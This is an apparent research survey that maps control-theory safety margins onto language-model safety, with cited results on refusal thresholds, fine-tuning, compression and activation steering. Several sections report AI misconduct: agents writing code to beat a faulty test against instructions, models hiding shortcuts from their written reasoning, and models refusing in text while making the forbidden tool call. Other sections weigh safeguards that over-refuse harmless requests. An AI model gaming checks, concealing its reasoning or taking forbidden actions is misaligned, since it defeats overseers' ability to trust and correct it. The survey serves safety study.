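A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the model's weights and on the context, which is all the text the model has received and written so far. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) treat this as a constrained control problem. The context is the state, the next token is the action, and each kind of violation has its own cost function and cost budget. Another parameter represents distribution shift. One value might stand for standard English, another for text with spelling mistakes, and a third for text altered to provoke toxic replies.

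Two almost identical contexts can have opposite meanings, so researchers also study the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads. They average the activations for harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and call the result the refusal direction, r. A request with activations a then gets the score

s = a · r / |r|.

If a model refused exactly when s was at least some threshold c, then s − c would work like h(x) for harmful requests, and a larger value would mean more room before the refusal fails. The actual relationship between s and refusal is looser. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one 92.7% of the time in ordinary chat on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B.

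| Control term | Warehouse robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed | Context and activations |
| Action | Motor command | Next token, or a command to other software (a tool call) |
| Limit | One metre from people | No prohibited output or action |
| Disturbance | Wet floor | New prompts, tools or languages, longer tasks, later training |
| Gain | Metres lost per unit of disturbance | Rise in violations per unit of disturbance |

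The terms of control theory match those of language models fairly well, but the theorems also need assumptions. Barrier functions and tubes need a bounded disturbance and a known gain, and a tube stays narrow only if feedback corrects errors. Calibrating for a shift requires a measurable distance between the old and new situations. All of these methods also need the limit to be set on the right variable.

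### The distance from chat to tools

A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may later work as an agent, which acts through tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, divided this change into steps. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with a prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools. Next they showed the models the relevant tools but asked for a reply in text. Finally they told the models to carry out the request with the tools. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused:

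| Model | Chat | Agent prompt only | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
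| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

The agent prompt made little difference, but refusals fell in every model once the tools were visible. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers used an AI judge for the first two conditions and checked for tool calls in the last two. Refusals fell further in the last column, which was scored the same way as the one before it.

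Refusal rates in chat poorly predicted the final rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused nearly the same share in chat, but one ended at 9.6% and the other at 78.0%. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the first and last columns is only 0.24. The activations still contained information about harm, but the models refused tool requests only at a much higher level of apparent harm. In control terms, the learned boundary had moved even though the danger was still detectable from the state.

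Pan and colleagues investigated which part of the agent's input caused the change. On their requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. They then measured how often the chat-derived score ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, where 50% would be chance:

| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Chat | 92.7% |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent input | 91.6% |
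| Agent, tools in the usual structured format | 74.0% |
| Agent, same tool descriptions as plain text | 88.5% |
| Agent, structured format with invented words | 77.6% |

The format of the tool descriptions mattered more than their meaning or length, which makes it hard to choose a useful distance between situations. A distance based on meaning would be small between the structured and plain descriptions, while one based on length would be large for the harmless padding. Total variation doesn't help either, because if every agent input contains a structured tool list and no chat input does, the distance is 1 for every model, and the resulting bound allows any failure rate.

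Longer tasks have a similar problem. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) studied models that process images and text, and found that a harmful request became less prominent as tool results accumulated. Restoring the original request and image before the final reply recovered some of the refusals. The two findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues had padded their inputs with role descriptions, and the content of the context seems to matter more than its length.

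Changing the language can also alter refusals. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), translation changed the safety behaviour of vision-language models more than image noise did. GPT-4.1's refusal rates moved by more than 25 percentage points across the changes tested, while those of the GPT-5 and Gemini families moved by less than 5 on average. Most of these disturbances made models more cautious, so they refused more often.

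### Disturbances with a known size

A bound on prompts is easy to state, since there are finitely many prompts of a given length, but it is useless in practice. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a tube that covers all of them would include almost anything the model can do.

Other disturbances do have a useful size. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, for example, and they can calculate the rounding error. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compressed Llama-3-8B-Instruct and, in separate tests, added random noise to its weights or activations. They measured noise in the activations as a fraction of the activations' normal variation. Two automatic judges then estimated how often the model gave harmful answers:

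| Disturbance | Harmful answers (Llama Guard 3) | Harmful answers (HarmBench classifier) | Accuracy on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 10.7% | 67.8% |
| 4-bit weights | 18.3% | 21.0% | 65.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0% | 25.7% | 56.0% |
| Activation noise of 0.08 | 19.3% | 20.3% | 60.6% |
| Activation noise of 0.10 | 37.3% | 25.7% | 56.9% |
| Strongest activation noise tested | 62.7% | 23.3% | 51.8% |

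Storing the weights in 4 bits lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points but roughly doubled the harmful answers. A developer who checked only general performance could easily miss the increase.

The gain was not constant either. The Llama Guard measure rose by about 1.4 percentage points per 0.01 of activation noise up to a noise level of 0.08, and by about 9 points per 0.01 between 0.08 and 0.10. Extending the first slope to 0.10 would have predicted 22%, but the measured value was 37%.

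The gain also depended on the judge. At the highest noise level, one judge found harmful content in 63% of answers and the other in 23%. The model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text at that level, so some of its answers may have been hard to classify.

Liu and colleagues define a "perturbation robustness gap" that resembles a gain:

Rob_ρ(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

where θ is the weights, f is the loss on safety training data, v is a random disturbance and ρ sets its size. But this is an average over random disturbances, whereas the gain in input-to-state safety bounds the worst one.

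A language model can tolerate a lot of random noise, which spreads over the whole network, and still be sensitive to a small, concentrated change. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how closely they matched a direction that separates safe from unsafe responses. Disturbing the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in safety loss. Disturbing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had much less effect.

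The same paper offers the closest thing to a safety margin in a model's weights. Its "bypass boundary" is the largest change in the safety-critical weights that does not lead to unsafe behaviour, which it estimates as

δ ≲ √(2(τ − L) / λ),

where L is the current safety loss, τ is the loss at which behaviour counts as unsafe, and λ is the steepest curvature of the loss along those weights. If the loss can rise by 0.02 and λ is 1, the radius is 0.2. Reducing λ to a quarter doubles it.

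The formula holds only for small changes and leaves out any slope that remains after training. With a slope of 0.1 in the worst direction, the radius in this example falls to 0.12. The loss is also an average over training examples, so it can stay below τ even when the model fails on a particular request.

The direction of a change matters in the activations too. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, added fixed vectors to the activations of six models to change traits such as openness. The share of unsafe answers to harmful requests without adversarial wording usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. Vectors tended to weaken refusals when they pointed against the refusal direction and strengthen them when they pointed along it, except in the smallest model. A limit on the vector's size alone would therefore have to be set for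 the worst direction.

### Later training

Many companies fine-tune a released model, training it further on their own data. Research since 2023 has shown that this can weaken refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) cites a safety loss of up to 25% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. According to *SafeTune* (2026), researchers have since replicated the effect across families of open-weight models.

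More recent measurements vary too much to give a single gain. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the rate of unsafe responses in three audio models from single-digit percentages to as much as 87.12%. The researchers filtered the recordings by a measure of proximity, so the highest figure may not be typical of ordinary data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning could lower or raise safety, depending on the benchmark and the judge, and that longer training generally improved it. A model fine-tuned to answer only yes or no may stop writing coherent replies, which makes the usual safety tests hard to interpret.

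Some of the variation comes from how the experiments are set up. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. One team may therefore fail to reproduce a gain that another team measured using nearly the same procedure.

Engineers can limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights, but they can't infer much about safety from that limit unless they know which weights move. According to *SafeTune*, safety is concentrated in a small part of the space of possible weight changes, and training on a broad range of tasks can overwrite that part.

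Ordinary fine-tuning also lacks corrective feedback, because nothing in the new objective measures the old limit. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for the damage, including "elasticity", a tendency for models to return quickly to the behaviour they learned before safety training. If that explanation is right, the model is like the balancing robot once it starts to tip, with φ above 1. The same amount of additional training could then do more damage to a model that had already moved further.

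### One accepted cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams, where each agent's context includes messages from the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how these messages affect agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Their instructions forbade writing code to get past the faulty test, and doing so counted as cheating.

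Agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and the same rule against cheating. A developer who measured the 7% rate and allowed for a tenfold increase would still have set the margin too low.

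Live teammates wrote these records, so the agents who saw a cheat may have been working on problems where cheating was easier. Vaid also ran an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect, so the response looks more like a switch than a constant gain. In another comparison, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated, but 30 of 68 did after reading just one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

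Not every model reacted this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, which shows that the large effect is not inherent to language models. Its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. The models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

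The experiments also test corrective feedback. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat next received a new problem and an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new context removed most of the increase in cheating, much as replanning from a measured state resets the error in a tube.

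In a larger experiment, Vaid placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. That is about 40% growth per round, or a φ of 1.4, although a share cannot keep growing at that rate. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. On a second problem, no agent cheated. The results do not show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use, because all the tasks involved programming with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

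### Limits on the wrong variable

A language model may follow a constraint in its text but violate it through its actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models with tools and found that models sometimes refused a request in text while also making the forbidden tool call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made the forbidden call in 211 of its 266 text refusals (79.3%). Prompts that stressed safety reduced this share, which then ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

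Strengthening the refusal signal from chat may not solve this. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a test with 2,304 prompts, found that this signal weakened in four of five models when they chose actions. But in four of the five, restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls, mostly by removing the call instead of making it safe. Most of the unsafe actions would therefore remain even with a wider margin on that signal.

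Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that acted on the wrong variable. It accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. A shortcut here is a way to pass a task's checks without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

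The shortcuts did not become rarer. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that features associated with shortcuts increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports the view that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although the affected run was small and not part of any production model.

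The penalty acted on the discussion of shortcuts in the written reasoning, which had merely accompanied the violation, as the orange vest had in the warehouse. A stronger penalty could have suppressed more of this discussion without reducing the shortcuts themselves. The penalty also made the written reasoning a misleading measure of the safety margin. A developer who counted the shortcuts mentioned there would have seen the margin appear to grow while it actually shrank.

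### The case for and against transfer

Chua and colleagues argue directly for transfer, claiming that explicit cost limits produce more robust rule-following than training on human preferences alone. In their test, an agent learned constraints for a text-based navigation task and violated them less often when the danger zones moved. The task is much simpler than operating software, but the result shows that a working training method can be built on the formal mapping.

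A more modest argument is that the analogy identifies what to measure. It distinguishes between a model's error under familiar conditions, the size of a shift, and the model's sensitivity to that shift. A developer using it would test the tool interface, the compressed version and the shared record separately, since a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Some of the statistical results carry over without a measure of distance between texts. Suppose a fifth of the harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B arrive as tool tasks and the rest as chat. With the refusal rates that Rodríguez and colleagues measured, the model would fail to refuse about 23% of all harmful requests, compared with 6% in chat alone. The total variation bound also remains useful if the only change is a new interface that handles a small share of requests. Both calculations need a reliable estimate of how often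 each situation occurs, and neither protects against someone who deliberately chooses the interface where the model is weakest.

The argument against applying the control results to language models is that a margin without a bound guarantees nothing. Chua and colleagues themselves describe existing alignment techniques as "provably insufficient" to guarantee robustness to all inputs and shifts. A control engineer can calculate a margin by multiplying the disturbance by a gain because both have known bounds. When the disturbance to a language model is a new tool or a teammate's message, nobody has a unit for its size, and its measured effect ranges from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points.

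This objection is decisive against using the theorems to certify a language model for open-ended use, but weaker against using them to plan tests. It also matters less when the developer controls the change. For example, a developer who compresses a model before release can test the exact version users will receive, and so need not predict its behaviour from the size of the rounding error.

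## Ways to give a language model's limits a margin

A developer who cannot bound the disturbances a language model will face can still add a margin by holding it to a stricter limit than the one it must satisfy. Researchers have built this margin into the score at which a system refuses, the harm budget used for training, the model's activations and its weights. A stricter limit in any of these places tends to catch some harmless requests too.

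### Thresholds and false refusals

Suppose a system gives each request a harm score and refuses every request above a threshold. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread but a higher mean, and the difference between the two means is the separation. The table shows the errors at each threshold:

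| Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests missed, separation of 2 | Harmful requests missed, separation of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% |

With a separation of 2, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 cuts missed harms from 31% to 7% but raises false refusals from 7% to 31%. Raising the separation to 3 while keeping the threshold at 1.5 achieves the same cut without increasing false refusals.

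Better separation also helps when conditions change. If a new tool format lowers the score of every harmful request by 0.5, a system with a separation of 2 and a threshold of 1.0 misses 31% of harmful requests instead of 16%. To get back to 16%, it would have to refuse 31% of harmless requests. After the same shift, a system with a separation of 3 and a threshold of 1.5 misses 16% of harmful requests and refuses 7% of harmless ones.

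Real models differ in separation as well as in threshold. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences in a screening test. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. If the scores follow the normal distributions above, the separation is about 1.3 for Sonnet 5 and 2.2 for Opus 4.8. Moving Sonnet 5's threshold until it refused only 6.6% of harmless sequences would leave it refusing about 40% of toxins. (Refusal is not the ideal response in this test, since a model that declines to look at a toxin has not screened it.)

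### Classifiers that check the output

Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside its models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while false refusals stayed below fixed limits, such as an increase of 0.5 percentage points on a public set of multi-turn conversations. They therefore based the margin on how many false refusals they would accept, rather than on an estimate of the distribution shift it had to withstand. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

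In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved the separation instead. Their classifier evaluates each answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. A first stage that takes little compute screens every exchange, and only a more accurate second stage can refuse. The second stage combines a conventional classifier with a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the main model's activations. If two scores each have a separation of 2 and their errors are independent, their average has a separation of 2.8. At a false refusal rate of 2.3%, averaging them would cut the share of harmful answers missed from 50% to about 20%. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the classifier and the probe pick up different signals.

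In a trial on production traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of conversations. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks by people looking for new strategies, it had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of all the versions tested. These attacks tested new kinds of cases, since the attackers could invent methods absent from the training data. The evidence for individual improvements is weaker. With both systems calibrated to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the rate of serious vulnerabilities was lower when the request and answer were read together, at about 9 per million attempts instead of 19. But those rates come from 2 and 13 discoveries, and if the systems were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

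A model can also assess its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each answer for Claude to assess whether the conversation was harmful. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessments improve as the models do, so they can separate harmful from harmless conversations better without a change in threshold. A 1% false-positive rate would still be high for automatic refusals, because if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 correct flags and 999 false ones. Zhang and colleagues use the assessments to prioritize conversations for human review.

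Developers sometimes loosen thresholds that block too many harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The company continued to block work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. A fall in blocks is not by itself evidence that a safeguard has become better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, because a looser threshold would also reduce blocks.

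### A stricter harm budget in training

Unlike a classifier's threshold, some methods change the model's own behaviour by tightening the limit during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. An earlier variant, Safe RLHF, learns two scores from human comparisons, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. It then maximizes the reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero.

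Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, replace the average with an upper confidence bound. Training has to satisfy

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the harm limit. The margin is K times the standard deviation, and K depends on the amount of data:

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n.

Here B is the number of answers in each training batch and n is the number set aside for a final test. The factors t_B and t_n come from Student's t-distribution and depend on the accepted chance of error, δ. The values 4 and 2 worked well in the experiments.

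With δ = 10% and n = 4,000, both t factors are about 1.3. Suppose a batch has 64 answers and the costs have a standard deviation of 5. The batch then adds 0.648 to K and the test set adds 0.041, for a total of 0.69. The margin is 5 × 0.69 = 3.4, so with a limit of zero, training must bring the average cost down to −3.4. Batches of 256 answers would reduce the margin to 1.8.

After training, the procedure tests the model on the answers kept aside. If their average cost plus 5 × 1.28/√4,000, or 0.10, exceeds the limit, the procedure returns no model. The training margin is much larger because the optimizer adjusts the model to its training data, which makes the cost measured on that data too low.

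In 30 trials with δ = 10%, every model passed the test and was safe on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. In single runs with stricter limits, Safe RLHF broke the limit at τ = −9 and −12, while the new method stayed within it. GPT-4, used as a judge on 100 new prompts, rated the new method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The stricter budget therefore did not visibly reduce helpfulness, although these comparisons do not separately measure refusals of harmless requests.

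All of these prompts were new examples of familiar kinds. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment, and that it can weaken if rare harmful prompts become common. Their margin covers only statistical uncertainty, one of the three parts of a margin, so it shrinks towards zero as the data grow, however large the coming shift is. A model trained to an average cost of −3.4 could stay within its limit after a shift that raised the average by 3.4, but the method doesn't estimate how much a new mix of prompts would raise it.

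The limit also applies to a learned score with an arbitrary zero. The cost model learns only which of two answers is more harmful, so adding 3 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well and use up most of the margin. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push harmful answers towards high costs and harmless ones towards low costs, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out. Like any limit on average cost, this one also allows a few very harmful answers.

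### Boundaries in the activations

A limit on the model's activations can apply to every token instead of an average. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, enclose the safe activations in a polytope, a region with flat sides called facets. If f stands for features computed from the activations, the safe set is every f with

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for each facet k,

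where φ_k sets the direction of the facet and ξ_k its position. Training uses examples labelled only safe or unsafe, yet some facets come to specialize in recognizable kinds of harm.

The margin is a parameter κ in the training loss. A safe example incurs a penalty unless φ_k · f is at most ξ_k − κ for every facet, and an unsafe example incurs one unless φ_k · f is at least ξ_k + κ for the facet assigned to it. This favours a boundary with an empty band of width 2κ/|φ_k| around it. However, the method does not apply the margin when the model generates text. If the model's activations leave the polytope, the method looks for the smallest change that satisfies φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k, which puts them back on the boundary. To keep a margin during generation, the designer would have to steer to ξ_k − κ instead.

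Chen and colleagues trained the polytope on the three most effective types of attack for each model and tested it on nine types, some familiar and some new. The attacks' average success rate across these types fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But when the researchers used the same polytope to refuse requests instead of steering the answers, Ministral-8B's MMLU accuracy fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. The boundary must have excluded many harmless exam questions, but this error had little effect on accuracy under steering because steering altered the activations and still let the model answer.

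Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replace the flat facets with a curved boundary, b(x) = 0, where x is the model's activations. They treat b as a control barrier function. Let u be the step that the activations take from one token to the next. At each token, the method chooses the step closest to the model's own that satisfies

∇b(x) · u + α(b(x) − δ) ≥ 0,

where ∇b(x) is the direction in which b rises fastest. Here δ is the safety margin and α sets the strength of the correction. The researchers set δ to zero, so this method too has no clearance in use. It does have a training margin, which pushes unsafe examples some distance past the boundary.

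They trained the barrier on nine types of attack and tested it on harmful requests that were new, but with the same attack types. A tenth type, which adapts to the defended model, appeared only in the tests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Nine familiar types, undefended | Nine familiar types, with barrier | New adaptive type, undefended | New adaptive type, with barrier |
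|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 24.8% |

Success against new examples of familiar attacks poorly predicted success against a new kind of attack. Gemma-2-9B resisted every familiar attack but failed against about half of the adaptive ones. In the same comparison, the safety polytope barely changed the adaptive attack's success rate on any model. It also let through 23.9% of familiar attacks on Ministral-8B, compared with 3.3% in Chen and colleagues' own tests, so the result depends heavily on the setup.

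Barriers transferred between categories of harm. A barrier trained on one of 14 categories cut the rate of harmful answers across all 14 from 22.8% to an average of 4.7%, and combining all 14 barriers cut it to 0.9%.

Stronger correction blocked more of the new attack but at a steep price. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B:

| Strength α | New adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
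|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

The harmless requests come from the XSTest benchmark and are worded to look dangerous, so the refusal rates would be lower on ordinary traffic. At the recommended strength of 0.01, the barrier more than halved the attack's success while raising refusals by less than two points. At higher strengths, the model lost much of its usefulness. The mathematics score fell by almost half even at the weakest setting. Three other steering methods caused a similar drop on this model, while the larger models' scores fell by less than two points, so the cause may be how this small model responds to steering in general.

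### Enforcing a distance from the boundary

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, build the missing clearance into the barrier itself. They define h as a toxicity threshold minus the current toxicity score, and require h to stay above a margin ε. To do this they use a function that grows without limit as h falls towards ε:

V = log(h / (h − ε)).

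Whenever h is below a chosen target, the controller has to reduce V, which pushes h back up. In an ideal continuous-time model with a suitable starting state, h never falls below the target or its starting value, whichever is lower. The margin can also cover error in the classifier. If the score used for control differs from the true score by at most η, a margin of ε on the control score guarantees a margin of at least ε − η on the true score.

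They tested this on a simulated model with only two tokens, each a point on a circle. With ε = 0.1 and a target of 0.3, the median closest approach to the toxicity limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier, but control effort rose 56-fold. In two of 150 undisturbed runs, h fell below the margin but not below zero, possibly because the simulation moves in discrete steps.

Under an adversarial disturbance of size 0.1, 18% of runs crossed the true limit, compared with 55% for the ordinary barrier. When the disturbance doubled, the shares rose to 65% and 78%, so most of the benefit was gone. The simulation produces no readable text, so it can't measure how much usefulness the method sacrifices. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed models, whose layers, sampling and limited room for correction violate the proof's assumptions.

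### Floors based on normal behaviour

All of these boundaries require examples of harm, whereas *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from a model's normal behaviour. The axis is the direction in the activations that separates a model acting as its usual helpful assistant from the same model playing other characters. Attacks that ask a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the three models tested. Models also drifted away from the assistant end of the axis without any attack, in conversations about users' emotional problems or the model's own nature.

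The defence, activation capping, puts a floor under the model's position on the axis. If v is the axis, with length 1, and p is the current position, the method changes the activations x to

x + max(τ − p, 0) v.

With a floor τ of 5, activations at position 3 move up by 2, and activations at 6 don't move. The researchers recorded 912,000 answers, some from the ordinary assistant and some in character, and tried floors at several percentiles of their positions. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the ordinary assistant's average position, so the floor leaves little slack below normal behaviour.

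Capping reduced harmful answers to the character-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. If an attack succeeded 65% to 89% of the time before capping, it would still succeed 26% to 35% of the time. The researchers also chose the floor and the layers by their results on these same attacks and tests, so both results are probably better than they would be on new ones. Position on the axis is also only loosely related to harm. A model moved about equally far from the assistant when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

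Changing the language directly tests the floor. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured the normal position of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. The model's ordinary, harmless state was above the English-calibrated floor in English but already below it in the other 30 languages. Capping would therefore alter normal answers in those languages, most of all in the ones with little text online.

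The direction of the axis transferred across languages better than the floor did. Yoo and colleagues pushed the model towards the assistant end during a character-based attack in nine languages, and the rate of clearly harmful help fell from 51% to 23%. At that strength, the English axis and the language's own axis gave results that did not differ significantly. A developer could therefore keep the axis and recalibrate the floor for each language, but would need to know in advance which languages and situations to calibrate for.

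### Varied and adversarial training

Chua and colleagues propose training a language model on a mixture of ordinary, misspelled and adversarial text, much as domain randomization varies a robot's simulator. Their method first learns cost functions from examples of good and bad behaviour, such as a polite answer and an insulting one. The margin comes from limiting conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few per cent of cases. If 95 of 100 conversations have a cost of 0 and five have a cost of 20, the overall average is 1 but the average of the worst 5% is 20. This policy would meet a budget of 1 on the overall average but exceed it on conditional value at risk. Their navigation test moved the danger zones but did not introduce a new kind of hazard.

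Yang and colleagues vary the model's weights instead of its inputs. Their method, ShaPO, trains the model to prefer safe answers even after the most damaging small change to its safety-critical weights. The margin is the size of that change, ρ. Each update has two steps:

1. Find the direction in the safety-critical weights along which the loss rises fastest, and move a distance ρ that way.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss there, and use it to update the original weights.

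For a small ρ, the worst-case loss is roughly

loss + ρ × slope + (ρ²/2) × curvature.

With a slope of 0.1, a curvature of 1 and ρ = 0.2, the worst case adds 0.04 to the loss. Training reduces this increase by finding weights where the loss is flatter. The designer has to choose ρ, since no measurement converts an expected change in prompts into a distance in the weights. The method protects only the 1% of neurons most closely linked to safety, because constraining the rest could harm other abilities. The extra gradient calculation takes computing time, so the training program runs it only at intervals.

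Yang and colleagues trained on one safety dataset and tested on it and four others. They also trained with some of the preference labels deliberately reversed. ShaPO consistently improved safety over standard preference training in these settings. The other four datasets contain requests from different sources and cover different harms, so they are a harder test than held-out examples. But they still contain only written requests, so the results don't show whether the margin holds when a model moves from conversation to using tools.

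### The loss of reasoning ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated problems, which researchers call the safety tax. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured this effect on s1.1-7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. They suspected that much of the loss came from the wording of the training data. Other models had usually written the examples, so training taught the model an unfamiliar style as well as safer answers.

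Their remedy is to have the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. A filter discards rewritten text that runs on too long or comments on the task instead of doing it, and restores the original. They compared both versions of three safety datasets, using four reasoning tests and three safety tests:

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, rewritten |
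|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
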